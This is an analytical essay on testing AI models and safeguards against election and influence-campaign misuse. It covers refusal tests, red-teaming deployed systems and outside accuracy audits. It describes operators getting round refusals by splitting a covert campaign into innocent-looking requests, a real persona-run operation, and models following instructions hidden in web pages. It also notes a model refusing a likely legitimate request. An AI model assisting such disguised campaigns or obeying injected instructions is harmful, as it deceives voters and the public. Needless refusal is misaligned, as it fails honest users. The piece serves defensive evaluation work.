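This result is useful because a model that refuses in conversation may still comply when working with tools. Mythos 5.1, for example, failed to refuse 16 of the 112 tasks in Anthropic's test of malicious computer use, which covers surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Harmlessness training evidently produces refusals more reliably for the influence campaigns than for some other work the model does on its own.

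The campaign instructions are easy to refuse, though, because they state the deceptive purpose openly, and Anthropic itself describes both scenarios as clear violations of its rules. A real operator could hide the purpose, or divide the work into parts that each look like ordinary campaigning. An honest campaign needs much of what an astroturfing operation needs, such as short political posts written for different audiences. The two differ in who controls the accounts, which the model often can't see.

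Claude sometimes detects the harmful purpose of a harmless-looking part. When a user asked Opus 5 to draft reactions to a debate from a set of fictional people, it declined because the posts could serve as templates for astroturfing. But a teacher preparing a media literacy class might make the same request. Refusing all such requests will fail honest users, but granting them all will help some dishonest ones.

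Real operators have got past refusals in the deployed product. The 2025 operation with more than 100 Claude-run personas pushed narratives favourable to the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Kenya and several European countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It promoted moderate political views and aimed for long-term engagement, which probably made individual requests look harmless. Claude models have changed since then, but the case shows that a deployed model can run part of a covert campaign because it doesn't detect the campaign or doesn't refuse.

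Anthropic's campaign test has 48 runs per model, so even if the fully trained Mythos 5.1 had refused every time, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 6%. Anthropic doesn't say how many times it gave the release version the task.

### Testing the whole system against attackers

Developers need a third test to measure how well the deployed system resists someone determined to get past it, because neither the prompt tests nor the refusal result measures this. Skilled people would have a fixed amount of time and money to try to get a working campaign out of the product, with its classifiers, monitoring and account enforcement switched on. They could change their approach after every refusal.

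Testers would record how long the attackers took to get useful help, whether the developer noticed, and how much of the campaign survived after it closed their accounts. They could then score the campaign with the rubric they use for the helpful-only model. If the helpful-only model scored 29.5 out of 32 and the best attackers managed 12, the safeguards would have lowered the attackers' score by 17.5 points. Honest campaign staff should use the same system during the test, so that the developer also learns how many legitimate requests the system blocks. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, while Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. Those blocks concern cybersecurity and biology, but they suggest that a developer can reduce false alarms without necessarily making misuse easier.

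Testing each layer separately and multiplying the failure rates would be simpler, but it could understate how many attacks get past both. If the model fails to refuse 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 10%, the two together miss 1% only if their failures are unrelated. A disguise that gets an attack past the model may well get it past the classifier too, and then the combined rate could be close to 10%.

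Additional layers can still make a large difference. When professional testers hid malicious instructions in web pages, Mythos 5 followed them in 29.7% of attempts. With Anthropic's strongest browser safeguards on, it followed none in any of the 129 scenarios. These attacks come from outsiders trying to hijack an honest user's assistant, so the result doesn't directly apply to a dishonest user. In an influence operation, monitoring would have to recognise that many individually acceptable requests belong to one deceptive campaign.

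Some of the automated attackers in Anthropic's tests practise on the test scenarios and get many attempts. Anthropic calls this deliberately permissive, because someone hiding instructions in a web page usually doesn't know exactly which system will read them. An election misuser, however, has an account with the system they want to use and can practise on it until the developer stops them.

Anthropic reports attempts to break its cybersecurity safeguards and says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The sections on elections and influence campaigns contain no comparable result. Readers know roughly what the model can do without refusal training, and that the deployed model refuses open requests, but not how much effort a serious operator would need to get past those refusals and use those capabilities.

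### Four combinations of ability and safeguards

A model can have low or high ability to run a harmful campaign, and its safeguards can be weak or strong. The table shows the release decision that each combination supports, considering only this risk.

| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ability** | Release, and repeat the ability test as tools improve | Release, and consider relaxing safeguards that block honest users |
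| **High ability** | Delay release, restrict access or strengthen the safeguards first | Release as a hosted service, keep the weights private and keep testing the safeguards |

If a model has low ability and weak safeguards, the decision to release it depends entirely on the helpful-only test. If the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, the safeguards would do little to stop misuse. The developer also has to specify which harm the results apply to. A model that can't keep ten accounts running can still write a message with the wrong polling date, so low ability to run campaigns doesn't justify weak safeguards against false voting information.

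When testing finds low ability and strong safeguards, the safeguards protect against misuse in case the ability test underestimated the model. They may do more harm than good if they often block legitimate political work. A developer that relaxes them should first check that the model scored well below the danger threshold. Otherwise, a small error in the test could mean that neither low ability nor safeguards prevent misuse.

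If a model has high ability and strong safeguards, the results can justify a hosted release but not downloadable weights, since users could remove the safeguards. The developer also has to keep the safeguards strong for as long as the model is available. If someone discovers a jailbreak six months after release, the model could then combine high ability with weak safeguards, the most dangerous combination, without any change to its weights.

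If the model is highly capable and its safeguards are weak, better refusals on plain requests may not be enough, and the developer would need to know where the system fails. If only new customers with many linked accounts get through, limiting those accounts might solve the problem. If almost anyone can get help by rewording the request, the developer should wait.

On a cautious reading, Mythos 5.1 belongs in the high-ability row because it scored near the maximum on the simulated campaigns. Its column is harder to determine. It refuses almost all open requests and handles about nine in ten escalating conversations well, but the published tests don't show how the deployed system would fare against a determined operator. Releasing it as a hosted service was defensible, provided that Anthropic's monitoring works against coordinated accounts, but releasing its weights would not have been.

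### Why one test can't replace the other

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of result combine. Suppose N people seriously try to use a model for a suppression campaign. Let s be the share who get past its safeguards, and c the share of those whose campaign then works. The number of working campaigns is:

N × s × c

Suppose 200 people try to misuse a model, 5% of them get past its safeguards, and 80% of those succeed. The result is eight campaigns. A second model might let 50% past but be so poor at the task that only 8% of those succeed, which also gives eight. The two models are equally harmful, but the first would seem much safer in a refusal test and the second would seem much safer in a helpful-only test.

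The ability result also determines how strong the safeguards have to be. If the developer will accept at most one working campaign per 200 serious attempts, s × c must be no higher than 0.5%. The safeguards can then fail for up to about 6% of misusers if c is 8%, but for only about 0.6% if c is 80%. A test of 300 prompts with no failures can't show a rate as low as 0.6%, because the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The developer would need about 480 prompts with no failures, and even then the result would apply only if real misusers' requests were like the test prompts.

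Developers should track both measurements from one release to the next, as Opus 5.5 illustrates. Its helpful-only version was more capable than Opus 5's on the influence test, and its release version was worse at handling conversations about influence operations. Together, these changes gave a misuser a somewhat better chance of getting help from a model that could help them more, even though each change might seem tolerable alone.

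### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's gpt-oss study tested models without refusals, but only for biology and cybersecurity. The company's closest equivalent for elections was in 2023, when outside experts tried to get GPT-4, including an early version with few safety measures, to produce propaganda.

For elections, OpenAI relies mainly on banning political manipulation and finding people who break the ban. Its investigators catch some, including the Kenyan operator, but an enforcement record can't show what a misuser would have achieved undetected.

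Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments provide much better evidence than Anthropic's tests do about whether a conversation with a model changes someone's mind. But the researchers don't describe a helpful-only version of the model, and Anthropic's tests provide better evidence about whether a model can keep a campaign running.

Because the companies measure different things, outsiders can't use these results to tell whose model would be most useful for election misuse. A developer that publishes a high score for a model tested without safeguards can also look more dangerous than one that publishes no score. A shared campaign test, run by the same outside group on helpful-only models from each company, would remove that disadvantage. It would also show whether a developer's new model adds anything to what misusers can already get elsewhere.

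### What outsiders can test

Anyone can question a public chatbot, so outside groups can test several companies' products without permission. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) offered some of the first public data comparing how AI models handle questions about elections. It concluded that the models needed more guardrails before voters could safely use them, and that official election websites and offices were still the most reliable sources.

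The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, published a more recent audit, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, in September 2026, two months before the US midterms. The audit checked whether six models' answers to voters' questions were accurate, specific and complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met that standard in 89% of responses and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 84%. The other four, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, scored between 61% and 66%.

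Sonnet 4.6 scored 64% in this audit, although Anthropic had found in April that the model responded appropriately to 99.8% of 600 election prompts. The two results don't conflict, because Anthropic checked whether the model declined harmful requests and helped with legitimate ones, while ISD checked whether its information was right and complete. A model can refuse every request for disinformation and still leave out a registration deadline. Anthropic had also found that Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 95% of questions about the midterms, but searching doesn't guarantee a complete answer.

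A model's wrong answers could cause people who believe them to miss the chance to vote, just as deliberate deception could, even when nobody misuses the model. In two responses, Muse Spark gave the date of the election as 4 November, the day after the polls closed. A fifth of DeepSeek's responses to English prompts relied on information from past elections. Developers can reduce these errors with current sources and links to election offices, but neither would stop someone from running fake accounts.

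A model's accuracy is also weak evidence of how useful it would be to a misuser. GPT-5.5 led ISD's ranking, which may mean it is well suited to informing voters, but the audit included no requests to deceive anyone. An operator might even prefer an accurate model, because knowing the real deadlines and rules makes it easier to write convincing false ones.

Outside groups could also send malicious prompts to public chatbots, as Williams and colleagues did with DisElect. But without a helpful-only version, they would struggle to tell whether a poor response came from the model's limits or its safeguards. They might also lose their accounts for breaking the terms of use, unless the developer had agreed to the test beforehand.

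ISD found that accuracy on general questions fell by 16% overall when it asked them in Spanish. Anthropic doesn't break down its election results by language, so they don't show whether refusals also weaken in Spanish. This matters because past suppression campaigns have targeted Spanish-speaking voters. An outside bilingual team could quickly test this by putting the same harmful and legitimate requests to a public chatbot in English and Spanish and comparing the refusal rates.
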